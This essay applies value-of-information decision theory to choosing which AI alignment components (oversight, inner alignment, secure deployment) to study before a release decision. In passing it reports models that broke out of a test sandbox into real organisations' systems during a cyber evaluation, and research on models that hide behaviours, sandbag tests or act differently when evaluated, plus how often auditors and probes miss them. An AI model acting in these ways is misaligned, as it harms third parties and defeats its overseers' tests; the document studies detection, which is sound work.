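# What it is worth to learn about one component of AI alignment when success needs several

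## Components, joint success and the value of information

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers have split it into parts, including how people can check the work of a capable system, how training shapes a system's goals, and how to run a system so that nobody can steal it and it cannot do serious damage. An advanced system may be safe only if work on several of these parts succeeds. In that case, good news about one part does not settle whether the system is safe, and the value of that news depends on what one believes about the other parts.

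The standard measure in decision theory of what it is worth to learn something is the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after learning it instead of before. Engineers use it to choose which parts of a pipeline network to inspect, and an oil company can use it to estimate what a seismic survey is worth before drilling. Applying it to alignment requires a list of components, a rule for how they combine, and a decision that the information could change.

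### Three components

A component is one condition that bears on whether an AI system is safe. Oversight, inner alignment and secure deployment make a workable short list, and all three appear in Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan's first line of defence is better oversight and more robust training, which aim to produce a model with sound goals. The second is monitoring and access control, which aim to limit the harm if the model turns out misaligned anyway.

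Oversight is the ability of people, with or without AI help, to judge and correct what an AI system does. It can fail in mundane ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with the company's training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards. Automated monitors flagged some of these tasks as defective, and human reviewers had to rule on each flag. The reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. A harder failure would be a system whose confident answers pass human review even though the system has information showing that they are wrong. Shah and his co-authors expect supervision to get more difficult as the gap in capability widens, so they plan to use AI for part of the job. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*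 (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that when developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to verify the oversight.

A model is inner aligned when the goals it has learned match those its developers meant to train into it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined the term for a narrower case, a trained model that itself searches for ways to score well on some internal objective. The paper contrasts inner alignment with outer alignment, which is whether the objective the programmers wrote down captures what they want. In its toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score would be the same either way.

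Something very similar happened in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin, the agent often missed it and ran on competently to the end of the level, though it still picked up the coin more often than an agent that ignored coins would have. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication and a fix. An agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The fix was easy because the researchers knew they had to distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level.

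Secure deployment means the system runs with access, permissions and safeguards that prevent theft, escape and serious unintended actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a clear failure of secure deployment. The company and an outside partner were testing how well Claude models could hack into a simulated network. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic later reviewed, models reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, they took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incidents happened in April 2026, but nobody at Anthropic or its partner noticed until July.

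Anthropic at first judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, it attributed them to both, citing weak operational security and models that were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task and explained away signs that their targets were real. A single event can therefore be evidence about more than one component, even though the components are separate questions.

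### Chains and spare engines

In reliability engineering, Lin, Song and Pozzi (2021), in *Optimal inspection of binary systems via value of information analysis*, study the two basic arrangements of parts that either work or fail. A series system, such as a chain, works only if every part works. A parallel system, such as an aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines, works if at least one part does. Applied to alignment, a series system corresponds to the conjunctive model, in which success requires every component to hold, and a parallel system corresponds to the disjunctive model, in which one is enough.

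Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the probabilities that the single components hold, and P for the joint success probability, the probability that they hold in the combination that success requires. If the components are independent, so that news about one carries no news about another, then

- conjunctive: P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃
- disjunctive: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

If success needs every component, its probability P cannot exceed that of the component least likely to hold, whether or not the components are independent. If any one component is enough, P cannot fall below that of the component most likely to hold. It is disputed which model describes alignment, and mixtures are possible. Google DeepMind's second line of defence, for instance, looks more like a backup than another requirement.

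### What a finding is worth

The theory of information value comes from the statistical decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000) developed methods for applying utility and subjective probability to practical sampling problems, where one has to decide how much evidence to collect before acting. In his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, Ronald Howard considered a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. He examined how much the company should pay to learn a fact, such as the lowest rival bid, before it names its own price.

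The calculation has two halves. First take the available actions, work out the expected payoff of each on present beliefs, and keep the best. Then imagine that the finding has arrived. For each thing it could reveal, update the beliefs, pick the best action again and note its expected payoff, and average these payoffs by how likely each revelation is. The value of information is the second number minus the first:

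value of information = average over possible findings of (best expected payoff after the finding) − (best expected payoff now)

The value of information, before subtracting the cost of the inquiry, is never negative, because anyone who learns something can still do what they would have done without it. It is zero when the same action is best whatever the finding. People easily overlook this because a finding can be surprising and scientifically important without changing what anyone does.

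A lecture in *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, describes an investor who already plans to buy a high-risk stock. An infallible expert says that the market will rise. The investor buys the stock as planned, so the forecast has made no difference to the return. The expert's advice was worth paying for only if the investor would have put the money elsewhere after a different forecast.

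### Proceeding or holding back

The decision that the information serves can be very simple. Someone must either proceed with an advanced AI system or hold back. Proceeding gains B if success holds and loses L if it does not, while holding back yields 0. The expected payoff of proceeding is therefore

P × B − (1 − P) × L

which is positive when P × (B + L) is greater than L, that is, when P exceeds

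t = L / (B + L)

This t is the decision threshold, the joint success probability above which proceeding is better than holding back. It depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If the loss from failure equals the gain from success, t is 0.5, and if the loss is 99 times the gain, t is 0.99. Lin and his co-authors give the same rule for maintenance, which is to repair the system when its probability of failure exceeds the cost of repair divided by the cost of failure. Holding back corresponds to repair. It gives up the gain B, while failure is B + L worse than success, so one should hold back when the probability of failure exceeds B / (B + L), which equals 1 − t.

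Now for some numbers, which are illustrative and not an estimate of anything. Let oversight hold with probability 0.9, inner alignment with 0.6 and secure deployment with 0.95, independently of one another. Let B = 1 and L = 4, so that t = 4/5 = 0.8. In the conjunctive model

P = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.513

Although each component is more likely than not to hold, the probability of overall success is only 0.513, far below the threshold. Proceeding has an expected payoff of 0.513 − 0.487 × 4, or about −1.44, compared with 0 for holding back, so holding back is the default.

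A finding can now have value only if it might raise P above 0.8. A study with even odds of raising P to 0.7 or lowering it to 0.326 is worth nothing here, even though either result would be a large shift in belief, because both leave P below the threshold. (The two values must average 0.513, because nobody can expect in advance to become more optimistic.) A study with even odds of moving P to 0.9 or to 0.126 does have value. After the good result, proceeding has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. After the bad one, the decision maker holds back and gets 0. The study is therefore worth half of 0.5, or 0.25.

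No finding in the example can be worth more than knowing for certain whether the whole system would succeed. Someone who knew that would proceed only if it would, for an expected gain of P × B = 0.513. If P were above the threshold, the default would be to proceed, and certainty would instead be worth the losses it avoided, (1 − P) × L. The value of certainty is highest at P = t, where both expressions equal 0.8 with these stakes. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) reviews proofs of the same pattern for other go/no-go decisions, in which, under certain conditions, information is worth most to a decision maker who is indifferent between the two actions.

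### Who decides, and what the model leaves out

The obvious decision maker is a developer choosing whether to release a new model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for example, already puts some of the reasoning in writing and works through specific pathways by which its model Claude Mythos Preview might cause harm. A government faces a similar choice when it can permit or forbid a release.

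A developer and a government can disagree about whether to proceed even if they share every belief about the components, because B and L depend on whose gains and losses count. Suppose the developer would bear only a quarter of the loss in the example and the public would bear the rest. The developer's L is then 1 and its threshold is 0.5, so it proceeds at P = 0.513. A government that counts the whole loss would stop it. The same study can therefore be valuable to one of them and useless to the other.

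A research funder usually makes no release decisions itself. It buys information for others to act on, so the information's value depends on whether they would act on it. By the definition above, a finding that developers would ignore is worth nothing, even if the science is good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* aims to inform research funding, but it also observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

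Real developers also have options between the model's two actions, proceeding and holding back. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three leading developers could not rule out, from their own tests, that new AI models might help someone create biological weapons. The developers added stronger safeguards to those models, which is one such option. Bickel cites a proof that there is no general rule that extra options make information more valuable, even though they give a developer more ways to use it. Holding back is also not always worth 0. A developer that holds back may lose its position if rivals go ahead, and it may be pausing only briefly before deciding again. For example, Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests after the July incidents and resumed them once it had new precautions in place.

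A bigger omission is repair. Lin and his co-authors imagine two parts in series, one of which is known to be broken, with even odds as to which. Inspecting one part has no value for a go/no-go decision, because the system fails whatever the inspection shows. But it is valuable to an engineer who can replace a part, because it reveals which one to replace. The two-action model covers only the go/no-go decision, so it undervalues any finding whose main use is to guide further work.

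The model also assumes that the decision maker is neutral towards risk. In Bickel's example of an oil company, risk aversion raises the value of perfect information about a well from $3.96 million to $4.90 million, though in other problems it can lower the value. The model uses the same L whichever component fails, but L is unlikely to be the same for a stolen model as for a model with bad goals. It also assumes that resolving a component means learning for certain whether it holds, whereas real tests raise false alarms and miss real faults. The value calculated for a perfect test is therefore the most that a fallible test of the same component could be worth.

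## When every component must hold

In the conjunctive model, learning that one component fails is enough to conclude that the whole system will fail, while learning that it holds rules out only one way to fail. The value of learning whether a component holds depends on this asymmetry and on what the decision maker would do without the finding.

### Two defaults, two formulas

Suppose a study will reveal for certain whether component i holds. If the component does not hold, the joint success probability P drops to 0. If it does, P rises to P / pᵢ, because success requires component i, which has probability pᵢ of holding. In the running example, P is 0.513. Learning that oversight holds (probability 0.9) would raise it to 0.57, and learning that inner alignment holds (probability 0.6) would raise it to 0.855.

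Take first a decision maker who will proceed unless something changes, because P is already above the threshold t. Good news pushes P higher still, so they proceed as planned and the study has made no difference. Bad news arrives with probability 1 − pᵢ. It makes them hold back, which spares them a loss of L that they were otherwise certain to suffer. The study is therefore worth

value = (1 − pᵢ) × L

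The other components do not appear in this formula. They matter only because they helped to put P above the threshold.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), the economist Ben Bernanke found the same one-sidedness in a model of irreversible investments. An investor can commit now or pay to wait for news. The investor should commit now if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. It doesn't matter how good the good news might be. In the alignment model, the probability of exposing a mistake is 1 − pᵢ and its size is L, so a developer inclined to release a system should wait for a study only if the loss from waiting is less than (1 − pᵢ) × L.

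Now take a decision maker who will hold back unless something changes, because P is below t. Their payoff without the study is 0. Bad news confirms what they were going to do anyway. Good news can change the decision, but only if P / pᵢ exceeds t. In that case the expected payoff of proceeding after good news is (P / pᵢ) × (B + L) − L. Good news has probability pᵢ, so the study is worth

pᵢ × [(P / pᵢ) × (B + L) − L] = P × (B + L) − pᵢ × L

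Because L equals t × (B + L), this simplifies, and including the case where good news is not good enough gives

value = (B + L) × the larger of 0 and (P − t × pᵢ)

When P is exactly t, the two formulas give the same answer.

People with different defaults should therefore want different kinds of evidence. Someone who would release a system by default gains only from studies that could reveal a fatal flaw, while someone who would hold it back gains only from studies that could greatly reassure them. Even a striking demonstration that a model has bad goals has no value for the second person's decision about release, although it may well help engineers work out what to repair.

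### How the other components limit the value

If the components are independent, P / pᵢ is the product of the other components' probabilities, which cannot exceed the smallest of them. So if another component has a probability below t, certainty that component i holds cannot raise P above t, and resolving component i is worth nothing. For example, if the probability that inner alignment holds is below t, a team could prove that its oversight works and the decision would stay the same.

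So if two components are below t, no single component is worth resolving alone. Resolving even the weakest would leave the second weakest below t, so only a programme that resolved several components together could change the decision. The value of resolving one component can also be zero when no other component is below t. Two others at 0.85 each, for example, have a product of about 0.72, which is still short of a threshold of 0.8.

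The table applies the formulas to the running example, with a gain from success of B = 1 and two different losses from failure.

| Component | Probability that it holds | P after learning that it holds | Value if L = 4 (t = 0.8) | Value if L = 0.5 (t = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Inner alignment | 0.6 | 0.855 | 0.165 | 0.2 |
| Secure deployment | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.025 |

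With L = 4, the default is to hold back. Learning whether inner alignment holds is worth 5 × (0.513 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.165, about a third of the value of knowing for certain whether the whole system would succeed. Learning about either oversight or deployment is worth nothing, because even good news would leave P well below 0.8.

With L = 0.5, the threshold falls to a third and the default is to proceed. Learning about any component now has some value, because bad news about it would stop the release. Learning whether inner alignment holds is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, most of the 0.2435 that certainty about the whole system would be worth. The two columns assume the same beliefs about the components and differ only in the stakes.

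People find it hard to say where their threshold lies. Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may have tuberculosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that estimated the probability of disease above which treatment is better than no treatment. In Rwanda, health professionals intuitively put it at 52.5%. Thresholds calculated from the harms and benefits of treatment ranged from 2.7% to 11.9%, and the highest figure included cost and the regret of treating someone unnecessarily. If AI developers and regulators are no better at judging their own thresholds, two of them could agree on every component and still disagree completely about which studies are worth funding.

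Common measures of a component's importance leave out the threshold. Birnbaum's measure, a standard one in reliability engineering, is the difference between the system's failure probability when the component is broken and when it is intact. In the example it equals the third column of the table, so by this measure oversight is two-thirds as important as inner alignment. Yet with L = 4, learning whether oversight holds is worth nothing. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, criticize importance measures in general for not showing whether an event could change the decision. They propose a measure based on the value of information that includes the risk threshold, and illustrate it with a loss-of-coolant accident at a nuclear test reactor.

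When the default is to hold back, a small change in belief about one component can greatly change the value of resolving another. With L = 4, resolving inner alignment is worth 3 × (q − 0.8) when q, the product of the other two probabilities, is above 0.8. At present q is 0.855, but if the probability of oversight were 0.84 instead of 0.9, q would be 0.798 and the value would be zero. If oversight and deployment were both certain to hold, the value would be 0.6. Two funders who agree about inner alignment could therefore disagree about whether to study it, only because one is slightly more worried about oversight.

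Pessimism about a component does not always make it more worth studying, either. With L = 4, if the probability of inner alignment were 0.3 instead of 0.6, learning whether it holds would be worth half as much, because the good news that would change the decision would be half as likely. With L = 0.5, pessimism raises the value of learning, at least until it pushes P below the threshold and switches the default. For example, lowering the probability of inner alignment from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the value of learning whether it holds from 0.2 to 0.25.

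The value of learning whether oversight holds also depends on who decides about the release. If a government decides, counts the whole loss of 4 and holds back, the finding is worth nothing. If the developer decides, and proceeds because it bears only a quarter of the loss, there is a 0.1 probability that bad news about oversight would stop a release that would have caused a loss of 4 to society. Counting everyone's losses, the finding is then worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

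### Why the weakest link comes first

Inner alignment has the highest value in both columns of the table because it is the component least likely to hold. For a given P, both formulas give a higher value to a component with a lower probability of holding, so the least likely component always ranks first or ties for first.

In a paper on inspecting binary systems in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, Lin and colleagues proved a much more general result. It covers decisions about a series system as a whole, of which go/no-go is the simplest kind. If the tests are equally accurate, inspecting the component most likely to fail is worth the most, whatever the loss function and however the components depend on each other. The theorem allows any number of actions, so adding a third option, such as releasing to a few users, would not change the ranking. But the payoff of each action must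 depend only on whether the system would succeed, not on which component is at fault.

The proof compares what the paper calls posterior intervals. The ends of a test's interval are the values P would take after a fail and after a pass, which can be calculated before the test. (The paper works with the probability of failure, but the argument is the same.) With perfect tests, the interval runs from 0 to 0.57 for oversight, 0 to 0.855 for inner alignment and 0 to 0.54 for secure deployment. The intervals are nested, and the one for inner alignment is the widest.

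A wider interval that contains a narrower one always gives at least as much value. This follows from the shape of the graph of the best available expected payoff against P. With two actions, the graph is flat at 0 up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line. More actions add more bends, but the graph only bends upwards, because each action's expected payoff is a straight line and the decision maker picks the highest line at each P. A test replaces P with one of two new values that average out to P. The expected payoff after the test is the height, at P, of the straight line joining the points on the graph at those two values. Moving the two values further apart can only raise that height or leave it unchanged.

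The same conclusion follows from a less formal argument. Suppose we take a perfect test of inner alignment and change three out of every four fails, chosen at random, into passes. The test now passes 90% of the time (0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4). P is 0.513 / 0.9 = 0.57 after a pass and 0 after a fail, the same as for a perfect test of oversight. The scrambled test is therefore as useful for the go/no-go decision as a perfect test of oversight. Since scrambling can't make a test more useful, the original test of inner alignment must be at least as useful as the test of oversight.

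Neither argument requires the components to be independent, because good news about component i raises P to P / pᵢ either way. The earlier result about zero value does require independence, because if one component holding makes the others more likely to hold, good news about it can raise P above the threshold even when another component's probability was below t.

Equally accurate tests that sometimes make mistakes also produce nested intervals. A system that would succeed has only sound components, so its chance of passing is the same whichever component is tested. Across all systems, the weakest component passes least often, so a pass on it is the strongest evidence of success. It also fails most often, so the smallest share of its fails come from systems that would have succeeded, and a fail on it is the strongest evidence of failure. If the tests fail 10% of sound components and pass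 5% of unsound ones, the interval is about 0.12 to 0.82 for inner alignment, 0.28 to 0.57 for oversight, and 0.36 to 0.54 for deployment.

Lin and colleagues admit that their result for failed tests is not obvious. When a component that everyone already suspected fails its test, that is hardly a surprise, and the rest of the system is still relatively reliable. When a trusted component fails, the system is left depending on weaker ones. But the test is also more likely to be wrong when it fails a trusted component, and this second effect always outweighs the first.

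The same ranking holds for someone who has no decision to make and only wants to be less uncertain. *Importance measures for inspections in binary networks* (Lin, Pozzi and Song, 2019), an earlier conference paper, gives a shorter proof for perfect tests. The proof covers a broad class of penalties on uncertainty, including Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) also ranks the least reliable component of a series system first, using an importance measure based on entropy.

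Learning about the top-ranked component may still be worth nothing. If L were 9, the threshold would be 0.9, and even good news about inner alignment would leave P at 0.855, so resolving any of the three components would have zero value. The theorem also leaves out the cost of the tests. With L = 0.5, resolving inner alignment is worth four times as much as resolving oversight, but a funder should still choose oversight if the inner alignment study costs 0.18 and the oversight study costs 0.01.

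### Tests that make mistakes

Nobody has a perfect test of inner alignment. Suppose that a test wrongly fails 10% of sound models and wrongly passes some share m of unsound ones. With the numbers of the running example, a model passes with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × m, and

P after a pass = (0.513 × 0.9) / (0.54 + 0.4 × m)

With L = 4, this has to exceed 0.8 before anyone would proceed, which requires m, the share of unsound models that pass the test, to be below about 0.093. Above that limit, the test's value is zero. Below it, the value is 0.1485 − 1.6 × m. A test that passes 5% of unsound models is worth about 0.07, less than half the value of a perfect test.

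False alarms do much less damage here than misses. Each extra percentage point of unsound models missed lowers the expected payoff by 0.016, and an extra percentage point of false alarms lowers it by about a tenth as much. A false alarm means giving up a release whose expected payoff was modest even with inner alignment assured, while a miss means releasing a system that is certain to fail, at a loss of 4. A decision maker whose default is to hold back should therefore prefer a test that errs toward false alarms over one that errs toward misses.

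Medicine has a standard way to work out when a fallible test is worth using, which de Rooij and colleagues trace to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. The test can change what the doctor should do only if the probability of disease is high enough that a positive result would justify treatment and low enough that a negative result would justify withholding it. For a widely used genetic test, those limits were 6.2% and 96% in stable outpatients with HIV and possible tuberculosis of the lungs. Similarly, with L = 4 and the other components unchanged, the inner alignment test that misses 5% of unsound models can affect the decision only if the prior probability of inner alignment is between about 0.45 and 0.99.

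A limit of 9% is demanding by current standards. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model using various tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With the best tool, one of the guesses was right in 58.0% of runs, so the investigator missed the behaviour in 42%. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

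Newer tools do better on models trained on documents. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports discovery rates of about 83% to 91% on these models, using a tool that nudges a model's internal activity towards honesty. That is a miss rate of about 9% to 17%, so only the best result comes close to the limit. The comparison did not include the models that learned their behaviour from example conversations, which Sheshadri and colleagues found harder to audit.

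One recent test would clear the limit, at least in a constructed setting. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect statements the model believes are false. They then tested two models that each denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. A test of inner alignment with those error rates would be worth about 0.064 in the example. But the researchers knew which goal to ask about, while an auditor of a real model would have to guess. A model may also have bad goals that it does not know about and so cannot lie about.

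A high headline accuracy figure can also come with a high miss rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on recorded runs in which AI agents had falsified something. The probe scored 0.979 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the alarm set to go off on only 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsified runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. A busy monitoring team wants few false alarms, but for a decision maker who is holding back with L = 4, it would make sense to accept many more of them in exchange for fewer misses.

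Miss rates also depend on how a model cheats. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tried to catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately misrepresents itself on a test, by looking for odd patterns in its answers. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same as in the example, the method caught 28 of 31 runs with targeted sandbagging but only 11 of 31 with uniform sandbagging. If unsound models could choose how to cheat, the lower detection rate would be the one to plan around.

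In the worst case, the decision maker learns nothing from a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses models that behave differently when something about the situation suggests it is an evaluation. A model can act on any systematic difference, such as how testers phrase their prompts, even if it doesn't identify the evaluation for certain. If unsound models use such clues to behave just like sound ones, they pass just as often, so a pass does not change P.

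The same poor tests are worth much more to someone whose default is to proceed, because a test far too weak to justify a release can still be good enough to stop one. With L = 0.5, a fail only has to bring P below a third to change the decision. A test of inner alignment with 10% false alarms can then miss up to about 76% of unsound models before it loses all value. With the 42% miss rate from *AuditBench*, and assuming 10% false alarms, it would be worth about 0.07, compared with nothing when L = 4.

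Lin and colleagues point out that unequal test accuracy can also reverse the ranking of components. If L stays at 0.5 and the only test of inner alignment has 10% false alarms and misses 60% of unsound models, that test is worth about 0.033. A perfect test of oversight is worth 0.05, so the stronger component now ranks first. The intervals are no longer nested, since they run from about 0.23 to 0.59 for the inner alignment test and from 0 to 0.57 for the oversight test. In such cases the ranking depends on the stakes. At a threshold of 0.58, the poor test of inner alignment would still have a little value, while the perfect test of oversight would have none.

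## When one component is enough, and mixed cases

In the disjunctive model, the system is safe if any one component holds, so it fails only if every component fails. This redundancy can make failure extremely unlikely. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques, each of which should be enough on its own and has a 0.1 probability of failing. If they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion.

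### Formulas for the disjunctive model

Let q now be the probability that all the components fail, so that P = 1 − q. Suppose again that a study will show for certain whether component i holds. If it holds, P rises to 1, whatever the state of the other components. If it fails, the probability that all the components fail rises from q to q / (1 − pᵢ).

When the default is to hold back, only good news can change the decision. It arrives with probability pᵢ, and the decision maker can then proceed without any risk and gain B. The study is therefore worth

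value = pᵢ × B

Neither the loss L nor the other components appear in this formula. They matter only because they make holding back the default.

When the default is to proceed, only bad news can change the decision, and it does so only if the remaining components are too weak to keep P above the threshold t. In that case, proceeding after bad news would have a negative expected payoff of B − (B + L) × q / (1 − pᵢ), which the decision maker avoids by holding back. Bad news has probability 1 − pᵢ, so the study is worth

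value = the larger of 0 and q × (B + L) − (1 − pᵢ) × B

In the running example, q = 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.002, so P = 0.998. With L = 4 and a threshold of 0.8, the default is now to proceed. No single component is worth resolving, because even the worst finding, that deployment is not secure, would leave P at 0.96. Knowing whether the whole system would succeed is worth only 0.002 × 4 = 0.008, compared with 0.513 in the conjunctive model.

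Information about single components becomes valuable only when failure would be far worse than success would be good.

| Component | P after learning that it fails | Value if L = 4 (t = 0.8) | Value if L = 99 (t = 0.99) | Value if L = 999 (t = 0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 0.98 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Inner alignment | 0.995 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Secure deployment | 0.96 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

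With L = 99, the default is still to proceed, because P (0.998) is just above the threshold (0.99). Learning that deployment or oversight had failed would stop the release, but learning that inner alignment had failed would not, because the probability that oversight and deployment both fail is only 0.005. With L = 999, P is below the threshold, so the default is to hold back. Learning that any one component holds would then justify a release, so learning about a component is worth the probability that it holds, multiplied by B.

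When the default is to proceed and the components are independent, one component with a probability above the threshold t makes all the others not worth resolving, because it would keep P above t whatever a study found about them. With L = 4, oversight and deployment are both above the threshold of 0.8, so each makes the other and inner alignment not worth studying. In Dung and Mai's more extreme example, learning that one of the ten techniques had failed would raise the probability of failure to one in a billion, which could stop a release only if the loss from failure were about a billion times the gain from success.

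### Why the strongest component comes first

In both columns where the values are not all zero, secure deployment has the highest value and inner alignment the lowest, the reverse of their order in the conjunctive model. Lin and colleagues prove that inspecting the component most likely to hold is worth the most in parallel systems generally, under the same conditions as in their theorem for series systems.

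The proof again compares the two values that P could take after a test. With perfect tests, they are 0.96 and 1 for deployment, 0.98 and 1 for oversight, and 0.995 and 1 for inner alignment. The higher value is always 1 because good news about any component guarantees success. Bad news lowers P most when it concerns the component that was most likely to hold, which here is deployment. The interval between deployment's two values therefore contains the other two intervals.

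In a system with backups, checking the most trusted component can be worth the money because that component is the main reason to believe the system is safe. If it fails, safety depends on components that were already more doubtful. A failure of inner alignment would weaken the case for proceeding much less, because inner alignment had only a 0.4 probability of success.

The reversal also follows from a symmetry between the two models, which engineers call duality. A parallel system fails only if all its parts fail, just as a series system works only if all its parts work, so swapping success and failure throughout turns a result about one into a result about the other. In the formulas, this means replacing pᵢ with 1 − pᵢ and P with q, and exchanging B and L. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* uses the same symmetry and finds that its entropy-based measure ranks the most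 reliable component of a parallel system first.

The symmetry extends to errors in testing. Missing an unsound model did far more damage than a false alarm in the conjunctive model with L = 4, but false alarms do more damage in the disjunctive model with L = 99. There, a test of deployment that wrongly fails 10% of secure deployments and wrongly passes 5% of insecure ones is worth 0.0475, less than a third of the value of a perfect test. Nearly all of the difference comes from the false alarms, each of which makes the decision maker give up a release that was certain to succeed. A test that failed more than about 16% of secure deployments would be worth nothing, even if it never missed an insecure one.

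Backups also make it easier for a fallible test to justify a release, because an unsound model that the test misses causes a failure only if oversight and deployment fail as well. With L = 999, the default is to hold back, and a test of inner alignment with 10% false alarms has some value as long as it misses less than about 34% of unsound models. In the conjunctive model the limit was about 9%, even though the loss from a failure was only 4. The auditing tool that steers a model's activity towards honesty, which has miss rates of about 9% to 17%, would be worth about 0.27 to 0.4 here if it raised 10% false alarms and did as well on real models as on the test models.

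### A bottleneck with backups

Some components may be able to replace each other, while another has no substitute. If oversight works, people may be able to catch and correct a model that has learned bad goals. Shah and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a monitor that takes little compute checks everything a model produces and passes the most suspicious cases to more capable monitors. Conversely, a model with good goals might behave well even if nobody can judge its work. But neither good oversight nor good goals would help much if someone stole the model and retrained it.

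Suppose, then, that success requires secure deployment and either oversight or inner alignment. With the numbers of the running example,

P = 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912

This is above the threshold of 0.8 for L = 4, so the default is to proceed and only bad news can change the decision.

| Component | P after learning that it holds | P after learning that it fails | Value if L = 4 |
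|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.115 |
| Inner alignment | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0 |
| Secure deployment | 0.96 | 0 | 0.2 |

Bad news about deployment has a probability of only 0.05, but failure is then certain, so the decision maker avoids the whole loss of 4 by not proceeding. Bad news about oversight is twice as likely but less serious. Only inner alignment would then protect against bad behaviour, and proceeding would have an expected payoff of 0.57 − 0.43 × 4 = −1.15. Avoiding that expected loss one time in ten is worth 0.115.

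Inner alignment, the only component worth resolving in the conjunctive model, is no longer worth resolving here, while all the others are. It is as uncertain as before, but if it fails, oversight is reliable enough to keep P at 0.855, and the release goes ahead. Two funders could therefore agree on every probability and on the stakes but still want to pay for entirely different studies, because they disagree about whether oversight can make up for bad goals.

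The same news could also move the value of resolving inner alignment in opposite directions under the two models. Suppose the probability that oversight works is lowered from 0.9 to 0.84. In the conjunctive model, the value of resolving inner alignment falls from 0.165 to zero. In the mixed model, it rises from zero to 0.004, because oversight is no longer quite good enough to justify a release if inner alignment fails. If the probability falls to 0.8, the value in the mixed model rises to 0.08.

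Deployment is a bottleneck in this system, since nothing can replace it. Lin and colleagues analyse the same arrangement, with one component in series with a parallel pair, and work out when the bottleneck should come first. Learning that the bottleneck has failed is always the worst news, because it makes the system's failure certain. Learning that it works is also the best news if it is more likely to fail than both partners are to fail together. Then its interval contains those of the other two components, and it ranks first or ties for first whatever the stakes. Deployment narrowly meets this condition, because it fails with probability 0.05 and the probability that oversight and inner alignment both fail is 0.04.

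*Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* proves a related result for a covariance-based measure, which ranks a bottleneck above any other component that is at least as likely to hold. That result would not cover deployment here, because deployment is the component most likely to hold. Lin and colleagues' condition is easier to meet, since a bottleneck can be more reliable than either of its partners and still less reliable than the two combined.

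If the bottleneck becomes reliable enough, it is no longer always the most valuable component to learn about. Suppose the probability of secure deployment rises from 0.95 to 0.98. The chance that it fails is now 0.02, half the chance that oversight and inner alignment both fail. With L = 1, deployment is still the only component worth resolving, at 0.02. With L = 4, resolving oversight is worth 0.106 and resolving deployment only 0.08. Resolving oversight becomes worth more than resolving deployment when L is about 2.8. If a bottleneck is certain to hold, resolving it is worth nothing, however much depends on it.

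### Rankings that depend on the stakes

When neither of two intervals contains the other, each component is the better one to test at some stakes. If the threshold lies in the first interval but outside the second, only the first test can change the decision.

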